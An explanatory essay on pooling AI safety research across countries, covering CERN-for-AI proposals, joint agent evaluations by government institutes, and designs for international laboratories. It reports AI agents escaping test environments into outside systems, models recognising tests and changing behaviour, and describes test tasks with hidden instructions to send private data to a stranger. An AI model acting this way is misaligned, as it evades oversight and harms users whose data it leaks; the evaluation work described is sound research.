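# Pooling AI safety research across countries: the case for it, the free-rider problem and the record of shared scientific projects

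## What it means to pool AI research, and why countries might

Pooling means that two or more countries jointly pay for research, staff it or share its results. European governments have pooled particle physics research since 1954, when twelve of them founded CERN, the laboratory near Geneva. An international consortium later sequenced the human genome. Since 2017, scientists and politicians have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). Many proposals concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and how to make it safe. They range from the most modest, in which governments would publish their test results in one place, to the most ambitious, an international laboratory that would itself build the most advanced systems.

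Safety research studies how to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, including how to test them. A large branch of it is alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes this as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. One example is a method for detecting deception. A language model computes many internal numbers as it produces each answer, and researchers can train a small program to read those numbers and flag answers that conflict with information the model holds internally.

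Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. One example is the Transformer, the 2017 network design used in today's language models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a breakthrough that let developers get far more capable models from the same data and computing power.

Some findings are dual-use, meaning they can make AI safer but can also make it more capable or more dangerous. A familiar example is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Researchers developed the technique partly to make models do what people intend, but it also turned erratic text generators into assistants that companies could sell. Any plan to share safety research and keep capability research at home depends heavily on how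 common such findings are, because sharing one with another country also shares some capability.

### Public goods and club goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out those who do not pay. Bread is both, while a public good, such as the light from a lighthouse, is neither. Every passing ship can use the light without leaving less for others, and the keeper cannot hide it from captains who paid nothing. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, is excludable but not rival.

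Suppose a government institute develops the deception detector and publishes it. Teams in Seoul and Ottawa can then both use the method without limiting each other's use, and the institute cannot take it back from either, so the method is a public good. If the institute instead shares the unpublished method with only five partner institutes, all six can still use it at once, but everyone else is excluded, so it is a club good. The same method can be either kind of good depending on whether it is published, and a club that keeps it private can still publish it later, whereas publication cannot be reversed.

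Secrecy is a weak way to keep research from outsiders, though. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to withhold, whereas a supplier can physically withhold chips. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, observes that AI companies struggle to keep secrets from one another when so many staff move between companies and countries. A club built on an unpublished method may therefore end when someone who knows the method changes jobs.

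The textbook categories fit AI research imperfectly in two other ways. Anyone can read a published detector, but running it takes computing power and access to a model's internal workings, which many countries lack. Computing power is rival as well as excludable, so a shared pool of it has to be rationed, unlike a shared paper. Wide use could also make a detector less effective, because a developer who knows how it works might train a model that evades it, whether on purpose or by accident.

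When others gain from a research result without paying for it, economists call their gain a spillover. Spillovers benefit the world, but they tempt each country to free-ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Companies have a similar reason to underinvest in research. Chatham House, the London policy institute, reports that supporters of a joint body argue that profit-driven firms may produce too few of the tools everybody needs, such as benchmarks for a model's robustness, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful bias.

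Safety research has a further spillover that a club cannot confine to its members. If the six institutes use their secret detector to stop a dangerous model from going into service, countries that don't know about the detector are safer too. The lower risk is a public good wherever the accident would have crossed borders, even though the method is a club good. Members can thus withhold the knowledge from outsiders and still end up paying for their protection.

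### What countries can pool, and how closely

Countries can pool money, people, results, computing power and access to models. Money is the easiest to count. People may be the scarcest. Brundage argues that the best safety researcher or security engineer now helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most advanced systems. Results include negative ones, such as the finding that a test measures nothing useful.

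CERN's members built their own accelerator, but the models that AI safety researchers most need to study belong to companies, and a company's home government may also have a say in who gets access. An institute with money and good staff can therefore still have no current models to test. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on sharing American models with the British institute for early safety tests, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

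In the loosest form of pooling, each country funds and chooses its own research and shares what it finds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science largely works this way. According to the UK AI Security Institute (2026), it dates from 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members sometimes also lend staff time to a common task. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which are systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the exercise and other members contributed. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

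Nine national leaders and nine companies promised to share more of their AI safety work on 9 November 2026. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, they agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. Findings that the signatories class as sensitive will stay private or circulate within a limited group, and the declaration contains no rule for deciding which findings are sensitive.

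A common fund goes further, since contributors put money into one pot and somebody has to decide who receives it. One example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute set up in July 2025. It started with just over £15 million, has since grown to £27 million and has announced its first 60 grants. Its backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, but also OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropies, so it is only partly a case of countries pooling. The researchers stay at their own institutions, and a backer can withdraw without leaving a building or permanent staff unfunded.

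In a joint laboratory, several countries own and fund one research organisation, which employs its own staff, runs its own equipment and needs an agreed way of making decisions. The members gain scale, but they give up some control and find it harder to leave. A joint laboratory could do only safety research or could also build frontier AI, and supporters often use the same name for both.

### The phrase "CERN for AI"

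The name "CERN for AI" goes back to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, credits him with first proposing the idea in public, at the AI for Good summit there in 2017. In July of that year he made the case in a *New York Times* op-ed, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He argued that university laboratories were too small for a problem like machine reading, which needs several fields to advance together, and that corporate laboratories had the resources but used them for narrow commercial tasks. He looked "with envy" at CERN, which had thousands of scientists and billions in funding, and shared its results with the world.

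In the op-ed, Marcus wanted machines that could read, and he hoped an international mission would make AI "a public good, rather than the property of a privileged few". The op-ed is not about safety and does not contain the phrase "CERN for AI". The mission's published methods would be a public good in the economists' sense, like CERN's discoveries, which are open to everyone, but time on its computers would not be, because it would be scarce, like hours on CERN's accelerator.

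People have since applied the phrase to every scale of pooling. GCSP lists a "distributed network", a loose form of pooling, among its possible meanings, and says that projects such as ICAIN, a computing and AI network launched by Switzerland, have drawn on the analogy. The European Commission has used it for funding. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented InvestAI, a programme to raise capital for very large European computing centres, and called it "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, 2025). Science|Business reported that the Commission had earlier made the comparison for a planned European AI research council.

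Others mean an actual laboratory. Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, want the European Union to gather its talent and resources into a single effort to develop trustworthy models. Brundage envisions a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies and in time becomes the world's leading AI developer, though he admits the term can mean many things and doubts whether he will keep using it. Chatham House discusses a version that would study safety and leave building frontier systems to others.

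Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, object to the looser uses of the name "CERN". Both help to lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that has campaigned for a CERN for AI. They say CERN rests on a treaty, takes only public money, answers to no single government or company, can count on its funding for decades and concentrates its people and machines in one place. A public-private programme for computing centres has few of these features. Their objection to the name is fair, but it does not settle whether AI safety needs such an organisation. The closest the Commission has come to one so far is RAISE, a "virtual institute" that is to pool computing, data, talent and research funding across Europe. It began with a €107 million pilot, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. It was still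 in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Private companies build frontier AI, and most of the leading ones are in the United States and China, so nearly every other government has to live with systems it neither makes nor supervises. The harm from a failure would spread beyond the company's own country. In 2026 AI agents broke out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations, and an intrusion over the internet can reach a hospital abroad as easily as one nearby. On 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, cited such escapes when they called for mandatory testing before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier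 AI control call*. The signatories of the Paris Declaration added that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris Declaration, and the United States and China signed neither statement. Those two countries have begun to talk to each other, however. In mid-November, before a meeting between their presidents, the US treasury secretary said they would look for ways to share methods of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

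Those who want countries to pool research disagree about how far to go. Some would share only safety research and leave each country and company to develop its own systems. Others want a joint laboratory to build advanced AI, because they think rivals in a race will skimp on safety however many papers they exchange. Some opponents of pooling think a country does better to guard its lead. The accord that VOA reported is partly in line with this view, since the United States and nine partners agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Other opponents would put rules before research because they think the main shortage is of enforcement and political will. In October, some 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced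 AI* (Report, 2026). One can favour both such a body and a common research fund, but the two compete for the same ministers' attention.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. International research teams may work faster because they combine scarce skills, or slower because they must consult more people. Governments that praise a common fund may pay into it or wait for their neighbours to pay first. A joint laboratory would also have to keep up with companies that can raise money and hire people faster than a council of member states can vote. And if many safety findings turn out to be dual-use, even a shared repository of test results, the most modest scheme, would need someone to decide what goes in.

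## The case for sharing safety research and nothing more

Countries that compete to build the most capable AI could still share what they learn about making it safe. The argument starts from self-interest. Suppose country A has found a way to reduce the chance of a serious AI accident in country B, and such an accident would also hurt A, for instance by spreading over the internet to its banks. Let Δp be the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, H the harm that A would suffer from one, and L the yearly value of any competitive advantage that A gives up by sharing. Copying a finding costs almost nothing, so A gains from sharing it whenever

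Δp × H > L.

To take invented figures, if an accident would cost A $50 billion and sharing the finding lowers the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points, sharing is worth $50 million a year to A. A does not have to trust B or get anything back. Sharing most capability findings would leave A worse off, because L is large and the findings prevent no accidents. A government can therefore publish its safety findings and guard the rest without contradicting itself.

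*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same case in words. It describes some safety research as an "area of mutual interest", in which rivals lose little by cooperating, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on safety information and standards. Its candidates for cooperation include risk evaluations, standards for managing risk and the thresholds at which a risk should trigger action. It also gives a commercial reason to cooperate. A few well-publicised accidents in one country can turn people against a technology everywhere, so a developer can lose business through a rival's mistake.

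Sharing also saves experts' time. If institutes in five countries each build the same test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, four of them could have studied something else. Some repetition is worthwhile, since a second team may catch the first one's errors, but countries that share their work can choose what to repeat.

The inequality also shows where the argument can fail. If B's developers ignore the finding, Δp is zero. Bengio and colleagues concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Aviation is a less encouraging comparison here, because its manufacturers share information under common rules. Finlay (2026) recalls in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that governments set up a United Nations agency for this purpose in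 1944. B's developers might also respond to a safety finding by releasing a riskier system sooner, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. And L is small only for findings that reveal little about how to build stronger systems, and how much they reveal varies by topic.

Even where the inequality holds, it explains only why A would share a finding it already has, not why A would pay for the next one, which B might produce instead.

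### The AI Safety Project

A more ambitious version of the idea is a joint laboratory for safety research alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers such a laboratory, which it calls the AI Safety Project, alongside three other bodies that would assess the evidence, set standards and widen access to advanced AI. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and another, Miles Brundage, was then at OpenAI, so the plan came partly from people at the companies whose help it would need.

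Ho and colleagues expected views of AI risk to differ around the world, so they wanted those already concerned to start the project: the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups. They took CERN and the fusion project ITER as models but did not think the project had to be purely intergovernmental. The founders would give it a lot of computing power and a staff of engineers, and would negotiate access to the leading developers' models. The computing power matters because many safety questions can be answered only by experiment. To find out whether a new training method makes a model more reliable, for example, researchers have to train models with and without it.

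The project would then recruit leading experts in AI, AI safety and other relevant fields. Ho and colleagues hoped that its prestige and equipment would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. The staff would study how to measure a model's reliability and dangerous capabilities, how to train models that behave better, and how to run them securely in service, including monitoring them and responding to accidents. They would publish their safety findings for everyone, as a public good. Members could jointly own any commercially valuable by-products, or license them cheaply, and this club good would give other countries a reason to join.

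One of the two main dangers Ho and colleagues saw is that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier AI. Researchers may do their best work close to the systems they are trying to make safe, and a company that loses them has fewer people to object when it takes a risk. Dual appointments or advisory roles could let researchers contribute to both the project and the companies. This danger has probably grown since 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly use AI systems internally to oversee other AI systems, and an outside laboratory would have trouble studying that practice unless a company gave it access.

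The other danger is that researchers with enough access to a model could copy its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), imitate it by training another model on its answers, or work out how its developer built it. Companies would hesitate to risk their most valuable property, and a leak could spread dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting membership, dividing up information inside the project and matching each researcher's access to the task. People who design tests can often work by sending a model questions and reading its answers. Those who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but may be able to use an older and less sensitive model.

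These remedies have drawbacks. Ho and colleagues wanted broad membership in the long run so that developers around the world would recognise the results, yet restricting membership is one of their main safeguards. Outside testing has also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. If that problem persists, evaluators may need more of the inside access that companies are least willing to give.

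Ho and colleagues left open whether the project would be the best way to do safety research. Governments have not built it and have so far preferred looser arrangements.

### Agreeing on what to study

One of these arrangements is a common list of research priorities. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss what became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The document combines existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the British institute, and went through several rounds of comments and revision. It sorts the problems into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems already in use.

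People from 13 countries attended a second meeting in May 2026. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, which they call societal resilience. It covers preparing hospitals, software suppliers and the rest of society for failures that prevention doesn't stop. They also put more emphasis on models that detect that they are being tested, and on models whose weights anyone can download.

The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. This is good evidence that people from rival companies and countries can agree on which safety problems matter. It is weaker evidence that they would share solutions, since people can agree that a problem is important without revealing secrets. The list can guide people who fund research, but it doesn't provide any funding.

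The International AI Safety Report pools expert judgement by reviewing existing evidence about general-purpose AI and its risks. Bengio chairs it, and 29 governments back it. A small country can use it instead of assembling its own panel to read thousands of papers. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2026 edition's finding that some frontier systems can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly.

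Finlay, who heads the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, complains that such efforts have mostly proceeded separately. She hopes that a roadmap from the UN Global Dialogue on AI, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, will connect them, while a UN panel of 40 researchers supplies the evidence. Her complaint is only partly fair to the Singapore work and the International AI Safety Report, since the Singapore drafters drew on the report and Bengio helped to lead both.

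### Testing models together

Government institutes have gone beyond agreeing on priorities and have run tests together. Their network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya, but not China. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member had already dropped "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

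The new name fits the network's work, which is mostly measurement. Measurement is only part of safety research, because a good test can show that an AI agent leaks passwords without showing how to stop it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025, a larger group tested cybersecurity and how models behave in different languages. The third exercise, in July 2025, concerned AI agents, and the United States did not take part.

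*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. Britain led the cybersecurity tests, and Singapore led those on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the Singapore-led tests, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages and gave them to two agents, one based on a large proprietary model and the other on a smaller model with downloadable weights. The agents worked with simulated tools, so their mistakes could do no real damage.

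Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group were ordinary requests with a trap, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction or handled the trap safely. Human reviewers decided the results, and two other language models judged the same cases so the institutes could see how far to trust automatic judges.

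The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. Some failures involved no harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, such failures affected about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, so small differences between languages mean little.

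The results for the automatic judges are more useful to other testers. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the weaker one in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. An institute that relied on such a judge could certify an unsafe agent. Because the network published the error rates, other institutes can learn of this risk without first making the mistake themselves.

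The exercise also shows how sharing saves work. The institutes checked results in their own languages, including Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi, for which a single institute would struggle to find enough qualified reviewers. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Korea varied the setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect on safety, so others need not start with that question. Members still repeated work where an error would have spread, with Australia, Japan and Korea checking Singapore's ratings of the English results.

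The exercise showed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, then jointly tested this in 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and reported the work in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

The programme's weakness is its slow pace. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, from November 2026, lists no published network exercise after July 2025, and AI agents have changed a great deal in those sixteen months. The network has meanwhile turned to written guidance. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how outside evaluators should choose a test, draw out a model's full abilities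 and keep records that let others compare results. The members are still debating how much of a test evaluators should disclose.

### China's organisation and its talks with the United States

China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). Ten of them are African and twelve Asian (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026), and the others include Russia and Brazil. Kenya, which belongs to the institutes' network, also signed, according to the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*.

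The World AI Cooperation Organization is to have its headquarters in Shanghai and to promote cooperation and global governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the state news agency Xinhua's summary of the agreement, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The summary mentions no laboratory, research programme or budget. The organisation could one day pool safety research, but so far it is mainly a diplomatic commitment.

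The talks between China and the United States matter more for frontier AI because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

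Nine days later the presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In its statement, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump said that minimal safeguards would be good but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (the Czech news site iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). None of these accounts includes a date or format for exchanging test methods.

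The United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the meeting. The two governments are attempting roughly what this view recommends, cooperating on safety while competing hard on capability. How much they will share is still unknown. The promise about military decisions is a rule of conduct that either side could follow without learning anything from the other.

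### Exchanging practices and paying for research

Exchanging practices requires less of governments than having their staff produce a new result together, and a common research budget requires the most. Each step up also avoids more duplicated work.

| Effort | What countries pool | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Expert views on research priorities | Shared agenda |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert reviews of existing evidence | Shared assessment |
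| Network of institutes | Testing methods, staff time and results | Exchange of practices, with some joint research |
| Singapore-Korea study of data leaks | Staff time and results | Joint research |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A commitment to cooperate | Diplomatic body, with no research yet |
| US-China dialogue | Incident alerts and, if plans hold, testing practices | Exchange of practices |
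| AI Safety Project (proposal) | Money, staff, computing power and access to models | Jointly funded research |

Only the AI Safety Project would jointly fund research on a large scale, and nobody has built it. Among existing efforts, the British-led Alignment Project comes closest, though some of its funding is private. This pattern fits the inequality at the start of the argument. A government that already has a testing method can share it for little more than the cost of staff time, and may benefit even if nobody reciprocates. To join a research fund, it has to pay before there is any finding to share.

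## The case for a joint laboratory that builds advanced AI

A laboratory that only studies safety cannot make companies slow down or use its findings. Some supporters of pooling therefore want a joint laboratory to build the most advanced AI itself, so that the people who judge whether a system is safe also decide whether to train the next one.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made an influential argument for such a project in *Superintelligence* (2014). The title refers to AI that far exceeds people in almost every field. In the fifth chapter he asks whether the first project to build it could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world. That possibility gives every project close to building superintelligence a reason to hurry. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to the fourteenth chapter, summarises his worry that all of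 them would cut back on safety to improve their chances of being first.

Bostrom expects several benefits if the rivals join forces. No partner would have to fear losing to a less careful team, so they could spend more on safety and advance more slowly, giving everyone else time to respond. They would have less reason to fight over the race and more reason to share ideas for controlling the systems. They would also probably spread the gains more widely than a single winner would.

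Spreading the gains is fairer, and it may make a deal easier to reach. Extra wealth usually matters less to people the more they already have, so a guaranteed share can be worth more than a gamble on the whole. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize of 100 units, each has an even chance of winning, and each values an amount x at √x. Racing is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each country, while an agreed half share is worth √50, or about 7.1, so both do better by agreeing even if the race carries no danger.

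Bostrom cautions that the rich may in future find better uses for their money, such as buying more time, in which case extra money would lose its value less quickly. If each country valued the prize in simple proportion to its size, racing and sharing would both be worth 50, and the danger of the race would be the only remaining reason to share.

The example also shows why he favours starting early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. If one country's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, racing becomes worth 9 to it, while an equal share is still worth only 7.1. It will then refuse to join for less than 81 of the 100 units. The weaker country should still accept, since 19 units for certain are worth more to it than a one-in-ten chance of 100, but few governments could defend such an unequal treaty at home.

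Starting early is hard because few politicians care yet. Bostrom therefore suggested beginning with a moral commitment to what he called the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of everyone and according to widely shared ethical ideals. This promise is easy to make while no one is ahead. One reader objected in the guide's comments that whoever took the lead would stop sharing.

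Most of the leading AI developers in late 2026 are in the United States and China, so much of the uncertainty about who will lead, which Bostrom wanted to exploit, has gone. Those two countries have less reason than before to accept equal shares with other countries. His safety argument doesn't depend on that uncertainty, because an accident could harm the leader too.

Bostrom also thought that a joint project might need extreme security, even near-total isolation from the outside world. Miles Brundage, in a reply included in *Superintelligence 28*, answered that a highly secretive international effort makes less sense if AI advances slowly and in small steps. Such a project would have to hide its work for many years, and outside scientists could not check it or add to it. Progress since then has been fast, but it has come through a long series of models from several companies, which favours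 Brundage's view.

### Worldwide designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, went further than most by proposing an international laboratory with the sole right to develop AI beyond a set level. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some other plans rely on testing a system after its developer has finished it, but Hausenloy and colleagues fear that a system could become dangerous during training. If so, someone would have to watch every large training run and be able to stop it, which they think requires putting all such runs in one institution.

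Member countries would enforce the ban on everyone else by limiting computing power, which is easier to monitor than ideas. They would forbid any training run outside the laboratory of more than about 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, put the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at around 10²⁵, about ten times the limit. Cloud providers, which rent out computers and already record the size of each job, would block larger runs, and members would check on one another. Members would also track advanced chips and restrict their sale to countries outside the treaty. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

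Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so the consortium would have to lower the limit over time. Each reduction would extend the ban to more computers, including cheaper ones, so inspectors would have more owners to watch.

The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. They would build slightly more capable models only after succeeding, and if they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that little evidence yet supports the safer designs they have in mind, and that these could not compete with ordinary models trained on more computing power. The plan therefore needs the monopoly, since in an open market many customers would choose the stronger and less safe product. Hausenloy and colleagues compare the ban to the Montreal Protocol,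 the treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because makers of refrigerators could switch to a substitute that worked about as well.

Secrecy would be nearly as strict as Bostrom imagined. The laboratory would keep its sensitive systems off the internet and divide its staff into groups that know little of one another's work. Scientists would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, risk prison if they revealed secrets, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The laboratory would vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers in member countries, because a method that makes a small model as capable as a large one, for example, could also make the large one more dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first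 atomic bombs with about 130,000 people, as evidence that big projects can keep secrets. The precedent is mixed, because spies passed the project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

Any country could sign the treaty, and the United States and China might sponsor it. Under the ban, most members would give up building advanced AI and rely on a laboratory they could barely inspect. In return they would share its scientific and medical advances, and later part of the economic gains. The proposal contains little on how members would vote or remove the laboratory's leaders, though those rules would determine whether a country could trust the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that concentrating research could slow it, since independent groups try more approaches. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure.

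Brundage proposes a joint project that would start without a legal monopoly and earn its dominant position. A small group of companies and countries would start it, and others would join over time. They would first design chips and data centres secure enough to resist the best state hackers. Next they would pool safety research and agree on the conditions for building more capable models. They would wait until all this was in place to combine their computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human level. Finally they would distribute the results, for example through remote access and weaker versions that others could run themselves.

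He wants members to have good security before they pool new capabilities, because thieves would probably steal them otherwise. The joint safety research would go well beyond the exchanges that governments have tried so far. Companies would attack one another's models to find weaknesses, and outside scientists would study the inner workings of the most advanced models on site or through a controlled connection. Members would also ask the public how much risk to accept, for instance whether the next advance justifies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

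One of Brundage's main reasons for merging is that a project far ahead of all others can pause to fix a problem without losing its lead. When several companies are at about the same level, any that pauses may fall behind. If the merged project's lead is large enough, a small rival could not overtake it even by ignoring safety altogether. Brundage accepts that the pause could last only until the strongest outsiders threatened to catch up.

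He opposes making the whole project secret. Members must keep the models' weights secret, but outsiders cannot criticise a security design they cannot see. Other countries would also see a hidden project as an attempt to race ahead. He would still test whether teams can keep some technical insights from one another, so that a single defector could not take everything, although he worries that this would weaken trust.

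Gathering so much capability in one place could also concentrate power. Brundage would separate control of the computers from their location. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour. Riskier decisions would need approval from more parties, and randomly chosen people would make some of those decisions. Random selection would guard against a member that secretly runs its own project and uses its vote to slow the joint one. Brundage has not settled how to handle military uses of the technology.

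He would like the United States to lead from the start, with early help from its closest intelligence partners and from countries important to chipmaking, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China would have to join before long because of its strength in AI and Taiwan's role in chip production. To build trust, one company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, then raise that to 3 per cent after a second company matched it. Members could also sign pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed. Both methods make it less risky to go first, but it is still unclear whether a company would ever hand over most of its computing power. China might also be reluctant to join a project whose rules the United States and its allies had already written.

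The closest historical parallel is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. Brundage grants that his project could fail in the same way, but he sees two differences. Modern AI was developed mainly by companies rather than armed forces, and a single firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips. Control over that machine would help members keep chips from outsiders, but it gives the United States and China no extra reason to join.

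Critics also expect a slow bureaucracy. One commenter on *Superintelligence 28* compared Bostrom's idea to big software projects that finish late, over budget and full of faults. The commenter suggested that a single core team write the code and that teams from elsewhere study it and check it for errors. Brundage would leave work such as chip design to companies where they do it better, and would discuss in advance how to close the project if it failed.

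Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has repeatedly called for a laboratory like CERN in which countries would work together on the final steps towards AGI. In 2025 he said it would need to be paired with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a body like the United Nations, in which many countries would decide how to use the systems. His support is notable because his company would be among those with the most to give up.

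### A European laboratory

A smaller group of countries could start without waiting for the United States or China. *Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, gives a detailed plan for this, expanding on a proposal that Juijn and colleagues at the same think tank made the year before. The laboratory would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its foundational research would include studying how models work internally and designing models with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. Other teams would turn promising methods into large models, apply these to problems such as cybersecurity and power grids, and develop hardware, including chips with built-in features that help verify how the chips are used.

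Juijn and colleagues would fund three to ten programmes on approaches that companies neglect. They argue that companies mostly imitate one another and so are likely to fail together. They also do not want Europe to copy American companies, which have more computing power and years of private experience. The laboratory would have to accept many failures. In the later blueprint, success in about one programme in ten would be enough.

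The research would run on two tracks. On the first, programme directors would have wide freedom to choose which universities and companies across Europe receive grants. This track follows the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet. Each director would first spend three months defending their plan before the laboratory's leaders and independent experts, and each programme would end after five to seven years. On the second track, in-house teams would do work that needs close collaboration or strict security, such as training large models or research that could also help cyberattackers. Because the first track would bring money to many countries, their governments might more readily accept a central laboratory in just one of them.

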